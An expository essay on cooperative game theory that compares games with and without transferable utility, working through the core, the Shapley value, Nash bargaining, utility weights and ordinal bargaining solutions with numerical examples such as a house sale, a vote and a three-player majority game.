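# Cooperative games without transferable utility: the core, the value and the role of differentiability

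## Games with and without transferable utility

Cooperative game theory studies players who can make binding agreements. Non-cooperative theory analyzes individual players and allows only agreements that each of them has a reason to keep. A cooperative model omits the moves and their timing. It describes what each group of players could secure for its own members, and the problem is to determine how much each player will get, or ought to get.

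A coalition is a group of players who can act together, and the grand coalition, written N, contains all the players. In a game with transferable utility (a TU game), one number describes what a coalition can achieve, and its members can divide that number however they like. In a game with non-transferable utility (an NTU game), a set of payoff combinations describes what a coalition can achieve, because what one member gives up need not reach another unit for unit.

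Much of the theory concerns two solutions. The core consists of the divisions that no coalition can improve on for all its members. The Shapley value gives each player an average of what that player adds to the coalitions they might join. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, presents the core as the natural prediction where people can regroup freely and the Shapley value as a standard for dividing gains by contribution, but grants that authors sometimes disagree about this classification. The definition of the core stays almost the same when a set of possible payoffs, rather than a single number, describes what each coalition can achieve. The Shapley value is harder to extend because its definition subtracts one coalition's number from another's, and sets cannot be subtracted in that way. Theorists have proposed several replacements, which can give different answers for the same game.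 In large markets the core and the value often agree, depending on how smooth the markets are.

### One number per coalition

A TU game has a finite set of players and a characteristic function v, which gives each coalition S a number v(S), its worth. The empty coalition has worth zero. Theorists usually also assume superadditivity, which means that v(S ∪ T) is at least v(S) + v(T) whenever S and T have no members in common. A payoff vector lists one payoff for each player. It is feasible for S if the payoffs of the members of S sum to at most v(S).

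*Decentralized multilateral bargaining*, by Ju and Vidal-Puga, uses a three-player game in which v({1,2}) = v({1,3}) = v(N) = 6 and every other coalition has worth 0. The game could describe a house sale. Player 1 owns a house and has no use for it, while players 2 and 3 would each pay up to 6 for it. A second buyer adds nothing because there is only one house.

A payoff vector x = (x₁, x₂, x₃) is in the core if it divides v(N) exactly and gives every coalition at least its worth. For the house sale this means

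x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 6,  x₁ + x₂ ≥ 6,  x₁ + x₃ ≥ 6,  x₂ + x₃ ≥ 0,  and no negative payoffs.

The first two conditions leave nothing for player 3, and the first and third leave nothing for player 2, so the core is the single point (6, 0, 0). Competition between the buyers drives the price up to 6. Suppose player 2 is about to buy the house for 5, which gives the payoffs (5, 1, 0). Players 1 and 3 would get 5 in total, but they could get 6 by trading with each other. Player 3 can therefore offer 5.5, and both of them gain. The excluded buyer can make such an offer at every price below 6. Francis Edgeworth described stable allocations of this kind in 1881 under the name "final settlements", and Donald Gillies gave the core its game-theoretic definition in the 1950s.

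Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953. Hart, in *Classical Cooperative Theory II*, explains it with players who enter a room one at a time in a random order. Each newcomer collects a marginal contribution, which is the worth of the coalition in the room after the arrival minus its worth before. The Shapley value is the average over all orders. Three players can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Player 1 collects | Player 2 collects | Player 3 collects |
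|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The general formula for player i in a game with n players is

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S are in the room when i walks in. For player 2 only S = {1} contributes anything: the fraction is 1/6, the marginal contribution is 6, and the product is 1.

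Shapley derived the value from axioms. Hart's version has four. The payoffs add up to v(N). Two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same payoff. A player who never adds anything gets nothing. If one game is the sum of two others, its value is the sum of their values. Only one rule satisfies all four axioms, and the proof also gives a second way to compute it. For a set of players T, the "unanimity game" is worth 1 to any coalition containing all of T and 0 to every other. The first three axioms determine its value, which gives each member of T an equal share of 1 and everyone else nothing. Every TU game is a sum of positive and negative multiples of unanimity games, so the fourth axiom then determines the value of every TU game. The house sale is 6 times the unanimity game on {1, 2}, plus 6 times the one on {1, 3}, minus 6 times the one on all three players. Player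 1 gets 3 + 3 − 2 = 4, and each buyer gets 3 − 2 = 1. The multiples 6, 6 and −6 are the game's Harsanyi dividends, named after John Harsanyi. Sharing out dividends and averaging marginal contributions always give the same result in a TU game, but they can give different results in an NTU game.

The core gives the owner everything, but the value (4, 1, 1) gives each buyer 1. The value is not in the core because it gives players 1 and 2 a total of 5, and they could get 6 on their own. Hart describes the value as what a player would be willing to pay to take part in the game. Being one of two buyers is worth something to a person who doesn't yet know how the sale will go, even if competition later eliminates the profit.

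### When one number is enough

A worth of 6 accurately describes what players 1 and 2 can achieve together only if they can reach the payoffs (6, 0), (0, 6) and everything in between. In *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, Kaneko and Wooders separate two assumptions behind this, neither of which implies the other. The first, about tastes, is that some good, call it money, enters every player's utility as an added term, so that player i's utility is uᵢ(x) + m, where m is the money gained or lost and x is everything else about the outcome. The second, about the rules of the game, is that players may give money to one another.

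If both conditions hold, a coalition S can choose its total payoff separately from how to divide it. Its members pick the outcome that maximizes the sum of their uᵢ terms, then use payments to transfer payoff between them one for one. An allocation is Pareto-optimal for S if no alternative available to S makes one member better off and none worse off. Kaneko and Wooders prove that in a market with money of this kind, an allocation is Pareto-optimal for S exactly when the uᵢ terms sum to v(S), so v(S) alone determines the whole Pareto frontier.

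The assumption about tastes is strong. A buyer who would pay 6 for the house must be willing to pay 6 whether rich or poor, and nobody may run out of money during the bargaining. Kaneko and Wooders defend this as an approximation when the sums at stake are small relative to the players' incomes. They add that the defence is weaker in large games, where a solution may call for transfers larger than some players could afford. Each player's utility must rise with money at a constant rate, but the units of utility can be chosen freely. If a coin always adds 2 to one player's utility and 3 to another's, dividing the first scale by 2 and the second by 3 makes the transfer one for one.

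Money like this is sufficient for transferable utility but not necessary. Shubik (1966), in *Measurable, Transferable, Comparable Utility and Money*, points out that identical tastes can have a similar effect, provided that doubling a bundle of goods doubles its utility. Suppose two people both get utility √(xy) from x units of bread and y units of wine, and have 4 units of each to share. An efficient division gives one person a fraction t of both goods and the other the rest. Their utilities are 4t and 4(1 − t), which add up to 4 for every t, so a mixed basket of bread and wine serves as money. Bergstrom and Varian (1985), in *When Do Market Games Have Transferable Utility?*, found the exact condition for market games in general, subject to some regularity assumptions. Indirect utility, the most utility a person can buy at given prices with a given income, must have the Gorman polar form,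 meaning that it rises linearly with income at a rate that may depend on prices but is the same for everybody. Chiappori and Gugl (2020), in *Transferable utility and demand functions*, give necessary and sufficient conditions in terms of both what people buy and their indirect utility.

The single number that a TU game assigns to each coalition can mislead, as a voting example from Kaneko and Wooders shows. Three voters choose between x and y by majority. Outcome x gives them utilities (10, 10, 0), and y gives them (0, 0, 15). Adding up utilities as in a TU game gives v(12) = v(N) = 20 and v(13) = v(23) = 15, and a single voter can guarantee only 0. In this TU game the payoffs (5, 5, 10) are feasible. But to reach them, voters 1 and 2 would each have to pay 5 to voter 3, which most electoral rules forbid. Without payments, the only possible results are (10, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 15).

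The prediction also changes. If votes are for sale, the core is empty. A core allocation would have to give the three pairs at least 20, 15 and 15. Since each voter belongs to two pairs, the total would have to be at least 25, but only 20 is available. Voter 3 can always break up the pair {1, 2}, for instance by paying voter 1 a sum of 12 to support y. If votes are not for sale, voter 3 has nothing to offer, so voters 1 and 2 choose x and no coalition can upset the choice. Utility is linear in money in both cases, so the difference comes only from the rule about payments.

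### A set of payoffs for each coalition

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the 1944 book that launched game theory, von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that everyone in the economy pursues money, which is "freely transferable and identical, even in the quantitative sense" with the satisfaction that each person wants. They knew this was a simplification and called their attitude to the question of utility "mainly opportunistic", since they wanted to get on with a different problem. Shapley and Martin Shubik published an abstract on games with ordinal utilities in 1953, and Aumann and Peleg (1960) then rebuilt the theory without transferable utility in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern solutions to cooperative games without side payments*.

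In the older theory of games with transferable utility, a coalition S can secure a payoff vector for its members exactly when their payoffs add up to no more than v(S). As Aumann (1961) explains in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, without free transfers the set of payoff vectors that a coalition can secure may have a more complicated shape, which no single number describes. Aumann therefore let the characteristic function of an NTU game assign each coalition S the set V(S) of payoff vectors it can secure, each with one entry for every member of S.

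Three conditions on these sets are standard. V(S) is closed, which means that if the members can get as close as they like to a payoff vector, they can also reach it. V(S) is comprehensive, which means that if the members can reach a payoff vector, they can reach any other that gives each of them the same or less, if need be by throwing something away. And V is superadditive, which means that two coalitions with no common member can reach together whatever they can reach separately. Some theorems need further conditions. Aumann also requires each V(S) to be convex, so that a mixture of two reachable payoff vectors is reachable too, which is reasonable if the players can settle matters by lottery. For the Shapley value and its relatives, Ju and Vidal-Puga also assume that the frontier of V(S) is never parallel to an axis, so that at every efficient point one member can make another better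 off by giving up a little.

In the vote without payments, V(12) contains every pair of payoffs in which neither voter gets more than 10. V(13) contains every pair at or below either (10, 0) or (0, 15), so it has two corners. It excludes (12, 3), which the TU set of worth 15 would include.

TU games are a special case. A TU game with worth v(S) is the NTU game in which

V(S) = { x : the sum of xᵢ over the members of S is at most v(S) }.

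With transferable utility, the set of payoffs a coalition can achieve is a half-space. For two players, it is everything on or below a line of slope −1. In the house sale, V(12) is the set of pairs with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 6. A different slope changes little, as long as every coalition faces the same exchange rates. Ju and Vidal-Puga rewrite the same game with fixed rates λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, so that V(12) becomes λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ ≤ 6 and the other coalitions' constraints change in the same way. The value is then (4/λ₁, 1/λ₂, 1/λ₃), which is the original value in new units. A game is genuinely NTU when no such change of units turns it into a TU game, either because a frontier bends or because the exchange rate between two players depends on who else is in the coalition.

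The definition of the core hardly changes. A payoff vector x in V(N) is in the core if no coalition S has a vector y in V(S) that gives every member of S strictly more than x does. For half-spaces, this condition is equivalent to the inequalities used for the house sale, because the members of S can all do better exactly when x gives them less than v(S) in total, which leaves a shortfall they can share out.

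The Shapley value has no such direct translation. With transferable utility, player i's marginal contribution to a coalition S is the difference between two numbers, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). In an NTU game, a coalition has a set of feasible payoff vectors, and this set is replaced by one with an additional dimension when player i joins. To turn that change into a payoff for player i, one must either fix what the members of S receive or convert their payoffs into a common unit. Proposed NTU values differ in how they do this, and the differences depend on what the utility numbers mean.

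### Ordinal, cardinal and comparable utility

Utility is ordinal if its numbers are used only to rank outcomes. Shubik gives the example of a person whose utility for x units of one good and y units of another is xy. The bundles (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) then have utilities 1, 4 and 9. If we used √(xy) instead, the utilities would be 1, 2 and 3, but the ranking would be the same, so the two scales are equally good. Any transformation that preserves the order is allowed.

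Utility is cardinal if the sizes of the differences matter as well. Choices under risk can reveal these sizes. For example, a person might be indifferent between (2, 2) for certain and a gamble that gives (3, 3) with probability 4/9 and (0, 0) otherwise. If (0, 0) has utility 0 and (3, 3) has utility 9, then (2, 2) must have utility 4. This is consistent with the utility function xy but not with √(xy). The zero point and the unit are still arbitrary, as with temperature, where 5 degrees Celsius is the same as 41 degrees Fahrenheit. U can therefore be replaced only by aU + b, where a is positive.

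Utility is comparable between people if the units and zero points of their scales are also tied together, so that one can say a change matters more to one person than to another. Cardinal utility alone does not allow this, and Shubik uses an example to show the problem with adding utilities anyway. Two people share 2 units of good A and 2 units of good B. The first person's utility from a units of A and b units of B is a² + 2b, and the second's is a⁴ + 3b. The sum of utilities is largest, at 22, if the second person takes everything. But if the first person's scale is multiplied by 100, as cardinal utility permits, the sum is largest if the first person takes everything.

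In this example good B is a money because each person values it at a constant rate. It provides a neutral unit of measurement, though it does not make their utilities comparable. The 2 units of A are worth 2 units of B to the first person and 16/3 to the second, and rescaling either person's utility does not change these amounts. If both people have plenty of B, the second should have good A in any efficient arrangement, and a payment in B can settle how the gains are divided. The worth v(S) in a TU game is a sum in such units, so players transfer money rather than utility. Kaneko and Wooders accordingly insist that v(S) describes what a coalition can do, not whose satisfaction counts for more.

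Utilities can also be comparable without being transferable. Shubik imagines two heirs who agree that a painting is worth 100 to one and 80 to the other. They are not allowed to sell it, neither can afford to buy the other out, and cutting it in half would ruin it, so they can compare their satisfaction but have no way to share it.

The core depends only on ordinal information: what coalitions can achieve and which of two payoffs a player prefers. Any order-preserving rescaling of a player's utility therefore leaves the same outcomes in the core. In the vote without payments, changing voter 1's utility for x from 10 to 1,000 does not change the core. The Shapley value of a TU game requires more than ordinal information, because it averages amounts across orders of arrival. Kaneko and Wooders interpret those amounts as money and the average as the expected payoff of a risk-neutral player.

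In games without transferable utility (NTU games), there may be no money to average. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, argues that a value for bargaining cannot rest only on how players rank outcomes, because bargaining also depends on how strongly they want them. Shapley holds that cardinal utilities are enough, because the comparison between players can be a result of the solution rather than an input to it. An outcome qualifies as a value only if some set of scaling factors, one for each player, makes it both efficient and equitable. These factors are called utility weights.

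## Two people sharing a gain: how utility weights work

A trade between two people is enough to show what utility weights do. Trader 1 owns one unit of good a, trader 2 owns one unit of good b, and there is no money. If a trader ends up with a units of the first good and b units of the second, the utilities are

u₁ = (ab)^(1/2) for trader 1 and u₂ = (ab)^(1/4) for trader 2.

Each good is useless without the other, so both traders have utility 0 if they do not trade.

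Both traders rank bundles by the product ab, and there is as much of one good as of the other. In every efficient trade, therefore, each person holds the two goods in equal amounts: trader 1 gets some fraction t of both goods and trader 2 gets 1 − t. Their utilities are t and √(1 − t), which gives the efficient frontier

u₁ + u₂² = 1.

This frontier bends. When trader 1 has everything, giving up one hundredth of the goods costs 0.01 in u₁ and adds 0.1 to u₂. When trader 1 is down to the last hundredth, giving it up again costs 0.01 but adds only about 0.005 to u₂. No fixed exchange rate fits both ends, so no change of units turns the trade into a TU game. The core doesn't settle the matter either. Each trader alone can secure only 0, so every efficient split is in the core, including the two in which one trader takes everything. (A market with many such traders, which comes later, narrows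 the range a great deal.)

### The Nash solution

In 1950, John Nash proposed a way to pick one point. Roth (1977) describes the problem in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* as a convex set of feasible utility pairs and a status quo point, here (0, 0). Nash imposed four conditions. The outcome must be Pareto-optimal. If the problem treats the players symmetrically, they must get equal payoffs. Changing the zero point or unit of one player's utility must change only the numbers, not the real outcome. Finally, the choice must stay the same if other outcomes become unavailable, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The only rule that satisfies all four is to choose the point that maximizes the product of the players' gains over the status quo. Roth proved that the result still holds if we replace Pareto optimality with the requirement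 that each player get strictly more than the status quo.

For the two traders, the product of their utilities is t√(1 − t). It is largest where its square, t²(1 − t), is largest. The derivative of the square, 2t − 3t², is zero at t = 2/3, so u₁ = 2/3 and u₂ = √(1/3) ≈ 0.577. Trader 1 gets two thirds of each good and trader 2 gets one third.

A change of units shows why the four conditions force this answer. Multiplying u₁ by 3/2 and u₂ by √3 moves the proposed solution to (1, 1). In the new units the frontier is 2U₁ + U₂² = 3, which touches the line U₁ + U₂ = 2 at (1, 1) and otherwise lies below it. If the traders could reach every point on or below that line, symmetry and Pareto optimality would select (1, 1). The real feasible set is smaller but still contains (1, 1), so by the fourth condition (1, 1) remains the choice. Undoing the change of units gives (2/3, 0.577).

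The fourth condition is the controversial one. Aumann (1983), in *An Axiomatization of the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, defends it with a true story about a committee that chose one of three possible symposium speakers after long discussion. Aumann then remembered that one of the two rejected speakers could not have come anyway, and suggested reopening the question. The other members, eminent theorists who knew Nash's model well, laughed and went to lunch, even though one of them had recently attacked this condition. Aumann grants that the condition is unconvincing if a solution is supposed to be an average of what might happen, since removing outcomes can shift an average, but finds it compelling for a compromise that a group or an arbitrator settles on.

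### Weights that come out of the solution

The product of two people's utilities has no obvious meaning, but the Nash solution, which maximizes that product, can also be described with utility weights. Since u₁ = 1 − u₂² along the efficient frontier, a small increase in u₂ lowers u₁ by about 2u₂ times as much. At the Nash solution that rate is 2 × 0.577 = 1.155. If trader 1's utility has weight 1 and trader 2's has weight 1.155, the weighted sum u₁ + 1.155u₂ reaches its maximum over the feasible set at the Nash solution, where it equals 4/3. The two weighted gains are also equal there, since u₁ = 2/3 and 1.155 × 0.577 = 2/3.

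This holds for any smooth frontier. Where the product u₁u₂ is largest, a small move along the frontier leaves it unchanged, so the rate at which u₁ falls as u₂ rises must equal u₁/u₂. With weights in that ratio, the point is efficient and the weighted gains are equal. Hart calls this the "equal angles" property of the Nash solution and describes it as one point satisfying both a utilitarian and an egalitarian criterion with the same weights.

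Other weights fail one of the two tests. With weights (1, λ), where λ is at most 2, the weighted sum is largest at u₂ = λ/2 and u₁ = 1 − λ²/4.

| Weight on u₂ | Point with the largest weighted sum | Weighted gains there | Equal shares of the sum | Transfer needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.750, 0.500) | 0.750 and 0.500 | 0.625 each | 0.125 from trader 1 to trader 2 |
| 1.155 | (0.667, 0.577) | 0.667 and 0.667 | 0.667 each | none |
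| 1.5 | (0.438, 0.750) | 0.438 and 1.125 | 0.781 each | 0.344 from trader 2 to trader 1 |

With equal weights the traders would need to reach (0.625, 0.625), but they cannot, because 0.625 + 0.625² is about 1.016, more than the 1 available. The required transfer is zero only when 1 − λ²/4 = λ²/2, that is, when λ = 2/√3 ≈ 1.155.

A unit of trader 2's utility counts for 1.155 units of trader 1's. We solve for this number together with the payoffs, so nobody has to choose it beforehand. Hart (1994) describes the general method in *The Harsanyi Value*: first assume that some weights make the players' utilities comparable, then require them to be the "right" weights at the outcome they produce.

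### Shapley's procedure for any number of players

Shapley's paper on utility comparison, published in its final form in 1969, extends the method to any NTU game. It replaces the equal split with the Shapley value of a TU game, because with more than two players, some contribute more than others and smaller coalitions have options of their own.

1. Choose utility weights λ = (λ₁, …, λₙ), one for each player.
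2. Let the worth of each coalition S be the largest weighted sum of utilities it can reach, v_λ(S) = max Σ λᵢxᵢ, where x ranges over V(S) and the sum runs over the members of S. These worths form a TU game, the weighted game v_λ, in which players could hand weighted utility to one another.
3. Compute the Shapley value φ(v_λ) of that game.
4. Look for a payoff vector x in V(N) with λᵢxᵢ = φᵢ(v_λ) for every player i. If there is one, x is a Shapley NTU value. If there is none, discard the weights and try others.

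The fourth step eliminates the imaginary transfers. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes "hypothetical exchange rates" chosen so that the players can reach the transferable-utility solution without transferring anything.

With two players, the Shapley value of v_λ gives each player their own worth plus half of the joint gain, so the procedure gives the Nash solution. It also agrees with the older theory when utility is transferable. In the house sale, if two members of a coalition had different weights, the coalition could make its weighted sum arbitrarily large by shifting payoff to the member with the larger weight. Only equal weights give finite worths, and they again give (4, 1, 1). With three or more players, the result depends on how the method treats pairs and other intermediate coalitions. The Harsanyi value, worked out in a later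 case, treats them differently.

### Why suitable weights exist

In the table, the transfer runs from trader 1 to trader 2 when λ = 1 and in the other direction when λ = 1.5. The transfer changes continuously with λ, so it must be zero for some λ in between. With more players, the idea is the same but the argument needs a fixed-point theorem.

Scale the weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose that V(N) is convex, that payoffs are bounded, that the game is superadditive, and that each player alone can get exactly 0. For given weights, let x be a point of V(N) with the largest weighted sum. Player i receives λᵢxᵢ at that point but is due φᵢ(v_λ). Adjust the weights by the rule

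new λᵢ = λᵢ + ε [φᵢ(v_λ) − λᵢxᵢ],

where ε is a small positive number. Players who receive less than their due get a larger weight, which pulls the next efficient point toward them. The adjustments sum to zero, because the amounts received and the amounts due both add up to v_λ(N), so the new weights still add up to 1. They also stay non-negative if ε is small enough, because superadditivity guarantees that φᵢ(v_λ) is never below 0. The rule thus sends the set of possible weights into itself. Where the frontier has a flat stretch there may be several choices of x, but they form a convex set, and Kakutani's fixed-point theorem covers that case. The theorem supplies weights that the rule can leave unchanged, and for those weights φᵢ(v_λ) = λᵢxᵢ for every player.

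Shapley wrote that one can always find such exchange rates, but this requires some conditions. Aumann gives a two-player game that has no Shapley value. Each player can get 0 alone, but every joint outcome gives both of them less than 0 and satisfies x₁x₂² ≤ −1. A Shapley value would require the two weighted payoffs to be equal. Efficiency ties the weights to the slope of the frontier, and with those weights the payoffs could be equal only if the frontier were twice as steep as it is. Aumann reasonably calls the example "highly pathological", since the two players would do better not to cooperate.

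Zero weights are a more practical problem. The fixed-point theorem allows some λᵢ to be 0, and the condition λᵢxᵢ = φᵢ(v_λ) then becomes 0 = 0 whatever player i gets. Suppose players 1 and 2 can divide 1 unit of money between them. Player 3, by joining them, gets a benefit of up to 1 at no cost to the others, but cannot pay them anything. If λ₃ is positive, the benefit adds λ₃ to the worth of the grand coalition, and the Shapley value assigns a third of that addition to each player. Players 1 and 2 are then due payments that player 3 cannot make. The conditions can all hold only if λ₃ = 0, when player 3's benefit counts for nothing. The procedure then accepts (1/2, 1/2, x₃) for every x₃ from 0 to 1, so it does not determine player 3's payoff.

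Shapley allowed zero weights, but Aumann excludes them and calls their intuitive meaning "murky". Zero weights cannot arise if the frontier of V(N) is nowhere parallel to an axis, because every efficient point then has strictly positive weights. The example violates this condition because player 3's payoff can rise without lowering anyone else's. *The Shapley transfer value without zero weights* (1985) gives other conditions that guarantee a value with positive weights. Aumann reports that zero weights had played no significant part in economic and political applications until then.

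### What a kink does to the weights

Aumann's paper also derives the Shapley NTU value from axioms that combine Shapley's from 1953 with Nash's. The main new axiom is conditional additivity. If y is a value of one game and z a value of another, then y + z is a value of the sum of the two games, provided y + z is efficient in that sum. If the frontier of V(N) is smooth, meaning that only one set of weights (up to scale) fits each efficient point, the Shapley NTU value is the only rule that satisfies the axioms, although weights do not appear in them. Without independence of irrelevant alternatives, other rules also satisfy the remaining axioms, but every outcome they select is still a Shapley NTU value.

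Smoothness is necessary here because additivity can fail without it. Suppose two players can reach any payoffs with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 6 and x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 8, and each gets 0 alone. The two boundary lines meet in a corner at (4, 2). This point is the value, because weights (1, 2) make both weighted gains equal to 4. Now add a TU game in which every coalition is worth 0, so that its only value is (0, 0). The sum is a TU game worth 6, and its only value is (3, 3). But (4, 2) + (0, 0) = (4, 2) is efficient in the sum, so additivity would make it a value too.

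The conflict arises because the frontier has a corner at (4, 2), so many different weights make that point efficient, among them (1, 1) and (1, 2). The efficiency of the sum depends on (1, 1), while the fairness of (4, 2) depends on (1, 2). On a smooth frontier, efficiency and fairness must depend on the same weights, so this conflict cannot occur.

### Do the weights compare people?

Most economists think comparing utility between people is a poor foundation for a theory. Shapley agreed, but thought such comparisons could properly enter a theory as a "nonbasic, derivative concept". The terms that bargainers settle on imply a rate of exchange between their utilities, which the utility weights express. According to Aumann, Shapley saw the solution as the payoffs and the weights together, and considered the weights at least as important.

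The weight 1.155 is the amount u₁ has to fall, at the margin, for u₂ to rise by one unit. If trader 2 reports utility in units one tenth the size, u₂ becomes 10u₂ and the weight falls to 0.1155, but trader 2 still gets one third of the goods. The weight therefore does not measure satisfaction in any ordinary sense. It compares the two traders' utilities only within this trade, and the same two people would have different weights if they had different things to exchange.

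Someone looking for an independent standard of fairness could fairly object that this is circular, because the weights used to judge the gains equal come from the outcome being judged. The obvious alternative is to fix the weights first, but the aim of maximizing a weighted sum does not determine them. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) points out that every point on the efficient frontier maximizes some weighted sum, and that John Harsanyi's theorem in favour of such sums does not settle which weights to use. Here, any split t between 0 and 1 is optimal for the weight λ = 2√(1 − t), so only the requirement of equal gains singles out one split.

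*Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility* (Myerson, 1977) derives a fixed comparison of utilities. Four conditions, one of them about sequences of bargaining problems, together force a two-person solution to equalize gains on some utility scales. If those scales were u₁ and u₂, both traders would get a utility of 0.618, and trader 1 would have 62 percent of the goods. Replacing u₂ with 2·u₂ would raise trader 1's share to 83 percent, so if both describe trader 2 equally well, the split is undetermined. Shapley's method avoids this problem but is circular, which seems acceptable in a theory of what bargainers will agree on, as opposed to what they deserve.

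Aumann compares the weights to a principle that an arbitrator might apply. A set of weights is a criterion for comparing utilities, and it "applies" to a game if the compromise it produces is feasible. Several criteria may apply to one game, just as several laws may apply to one dispute, so a game with more than two players can have more than one value. Critics have often asked what the weights mean. The sharpest objections, from Roth and Wayne Shafer, concern games with three or more players.

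### When the scale bends

Multiplying u₂ by a positive constant doesn't change how the traders divide the goods, but squaring it does. Let w₂ = u₂² = (ab)^(1/2). Trader 2 ranks every bundle as before, but the frontier becomes u₁ + w₂ = 1 and the Nash solution moves to (1/2, 1/2), with equal weights. Trader 2 now gets half of each good instead of a third.

If the utilities describe choices under risk, the difference comes from trader 2's attitude to risk. With u₂, trader 2 is indifferent between a quarter of both goods for certain and a coin toss for everything or nothing, since √(1/4) = 1/2. With w₂, it would take half of both goods for certain to match the coin toss. The trader with u₂ is more afraid of ending up with nothing, which is a weakness in bargaining. Squaring u₂ therefore replaces trader 2 with someone who has the same tastes but is more willing to take risks. Shapley also derived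 cardinal utility without using risk, from comparisons of how strongly a person prefers one thing to another, and Qin and Shubik (2015) reconcile those axioms with the ones based on choices between gambles.

Shapley proved in the 1969 paper that, for two people, no solution that uses only their rankings of the outcomes can give both of them more than the status quo. Such a solution would have to respect every increasing change of scale, so its chosen point would have to move with the scales. The frontier u₁ + w₂ = 1 shows why this is impossible. Replacing u₁ by u₁² and w₂ by 1 − (1 − w₂)² is an increasing change on each scale between 0 and 1, and it leaves 0 and 1 fixed. It moves a frontier point (t, 1 − t) to (t², 1 − t²), which is also on the frontier, so the feasible set and the status quo stay the same. A rule that depends only on these must choose the same point as before. But to respect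 the change of scale, it must move any choice that gives both people a gain, for instance from (1/2, 1/2) to (1/4, 3/4).

Both demands can hold only at a point that the change of scale does not move, so each payoff must be 0 or 1. Safra and Samet, in *An Ordinal Solution to Bargaining Problems with Many Players*, list the four candidates: the status quo, the two outcomes in which one player takes everything, and the impossible point at which both do. Dropping the demand for efficiency would not help, because the change of scale moves every payoff that lies strictly between 0 and 1, whether the point is on the frontier or below it.

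### Ordinal solutions for three or more players

Surprisingly, the impossibility ends at two. Shubik published an ordinal solution for three players in 1982, and Kıbrıs (2004), in *Nash Bargaining in Ordinal Environments*, traces it to a 1974 report by Shapley and Shubik. Let the status quo be (a₁, a₂, a₃). There is exactly one point (x₁, x₂, x₃) for which

(a₁, x₂, x₃), (x₁, a₂, x₃) and (x₁, x₂, a₃)

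all lie on the efficient surface. In other words, any two players can have their x payoffs if the third stays at the status quo. Put x in the place of the status quo, find the next such point, and continue. The points converge to the efficient surface, and their limit is the solution.

Suppose three people divide 1 unit of a good and each person's utility equals the amount received. Starting from (0, 0, 0), any two payoffs must add up to 1, so everyone gets 1/2, for a total of 3/2, which is more than the 1 unit available. At the next step, any two payoffs must add up to the 1/2 left after the third person's share, so everyone gets 1/4, for a total of only 3/4. The next terms are 3/8 and 5/16, each the average of the two before it, and the sequence converges to 1/3.

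Each step depends only on which combinations of payoffs lie on the surface. An increasing change of scale relabels the payoffs but preserves this information. If the third person's utility is the square root of the amount received, Nash's product gives the three people 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5 of the good, but the ordinal solution still gives each of them a third. With two players, the same construction doesn't converge. For the frontier u₁ + w₂ = 1, it leads from (0, 0) to (1, 1), then back to (0, 0), and so on forever.

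Kıbrıs proved that this is the only ordinal, efficient and symmetric rule for three players that also satisfies a weakened form of Nash's independence condition. For more than three players, Safra and Samet showed that a suitable point x always exists, but there may be several. They therefore build a single point from the smallest or largest payoff that each player gets across these points. Increasing changes of scale do not affect this step. In *A family of ordinal solutions to bargaining problems with many players*, Samet and Safra (2005) constructed a continuum of solutions that are ordinal, symmetric and efficient, so those three properties alone cannot determine how four people should divide a gain.

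The rule also has some support as a prediction for three players. *A non-cooperative approach to the ordinal Shapley-Shubik rule* (Vidal-Puga, 2015) describes a bargaining game with offers, counter-offers and a fixed number of rounds. The game has an equilibrium that approaches the rule as the number of rounds grows. This equilibrium is unique only under extra assumptions about how indifferent players choose, including that they sometimes pick the option that most harms the first proposer.

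Another way around the impossibility is to base the solution on the goods rather than the payoffs. The proof works because different trades can produce the same set of utility pairs, and a rule that depends only on the pairs cannot distinguish between those trades. Alon and Lehrer define a bargaining problem by the parties' preferences, the resources at stake and the bundle each party keeps if talks fail, and they give axioms for competitive equilibrium as the solution. For the two traders, the equilibrium prices of a and b are equal. Each trader sells half a unit and buys half a unit, whether trader 2's utility is u₂, its square or any other increasing function of ab.

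## A three-player majority game: when the core exists

With only two traders, every efficient split was in the core. Adding a third player can leave the core empty, because pairs can then compete for members. Whether it does depends on how freely the members of a pair can share what they earn.

Suppose that any two of three players can earn 1 by working together, that a player alone earns 0, and that all three together have a total of M to divide as they like. In the TU version of this game, a pair may also divide its 1 freely. In the NTU version, each member of a pair gets at most 1/2, perhaps because the law makes two-person firms pay both partners equally. Then

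V(12) = { (x₁, x₂) : x₁ ≤ 1/2 and x₂ ≤ 1/2 },

and the same goes for the other pairs, while V(N) contains every payoff vector with x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ M.

In the TU version, a core payoff vector must give each pair at least 1. Adding the three conditions x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1 and x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1 counts every player's payoff twice, so the total must be at least 3/2. If M is smaller than that, the core is empty. Take M = 1, and suppose players 1 and 2 have settled on (1/2, 1/2, 0). Player 3 can offer player 1 the split (0.7, 0, 0.3). Player 2, now left with nothing, can offer player 3 the split (0, 1/2, 1/2), and such offers can continue without end.

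In the NTU version, player 3 cannot make such an offer, because player 1 already has 1/2 and no pair can give either member more. A pair can improve on a payoff vector only if both its members get less than 1/2. The core therefore consists of the vectors in which the payoffs sum to M, no player gets less than 0, and at least two players get 1/2 or more. Such vectors exist exactly when M is at least 1.

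| Total M | Core of the TU version | Core of the NTU version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1/2, 1/2) |
| between 1 and 3/2 | empty | three separate triangles |
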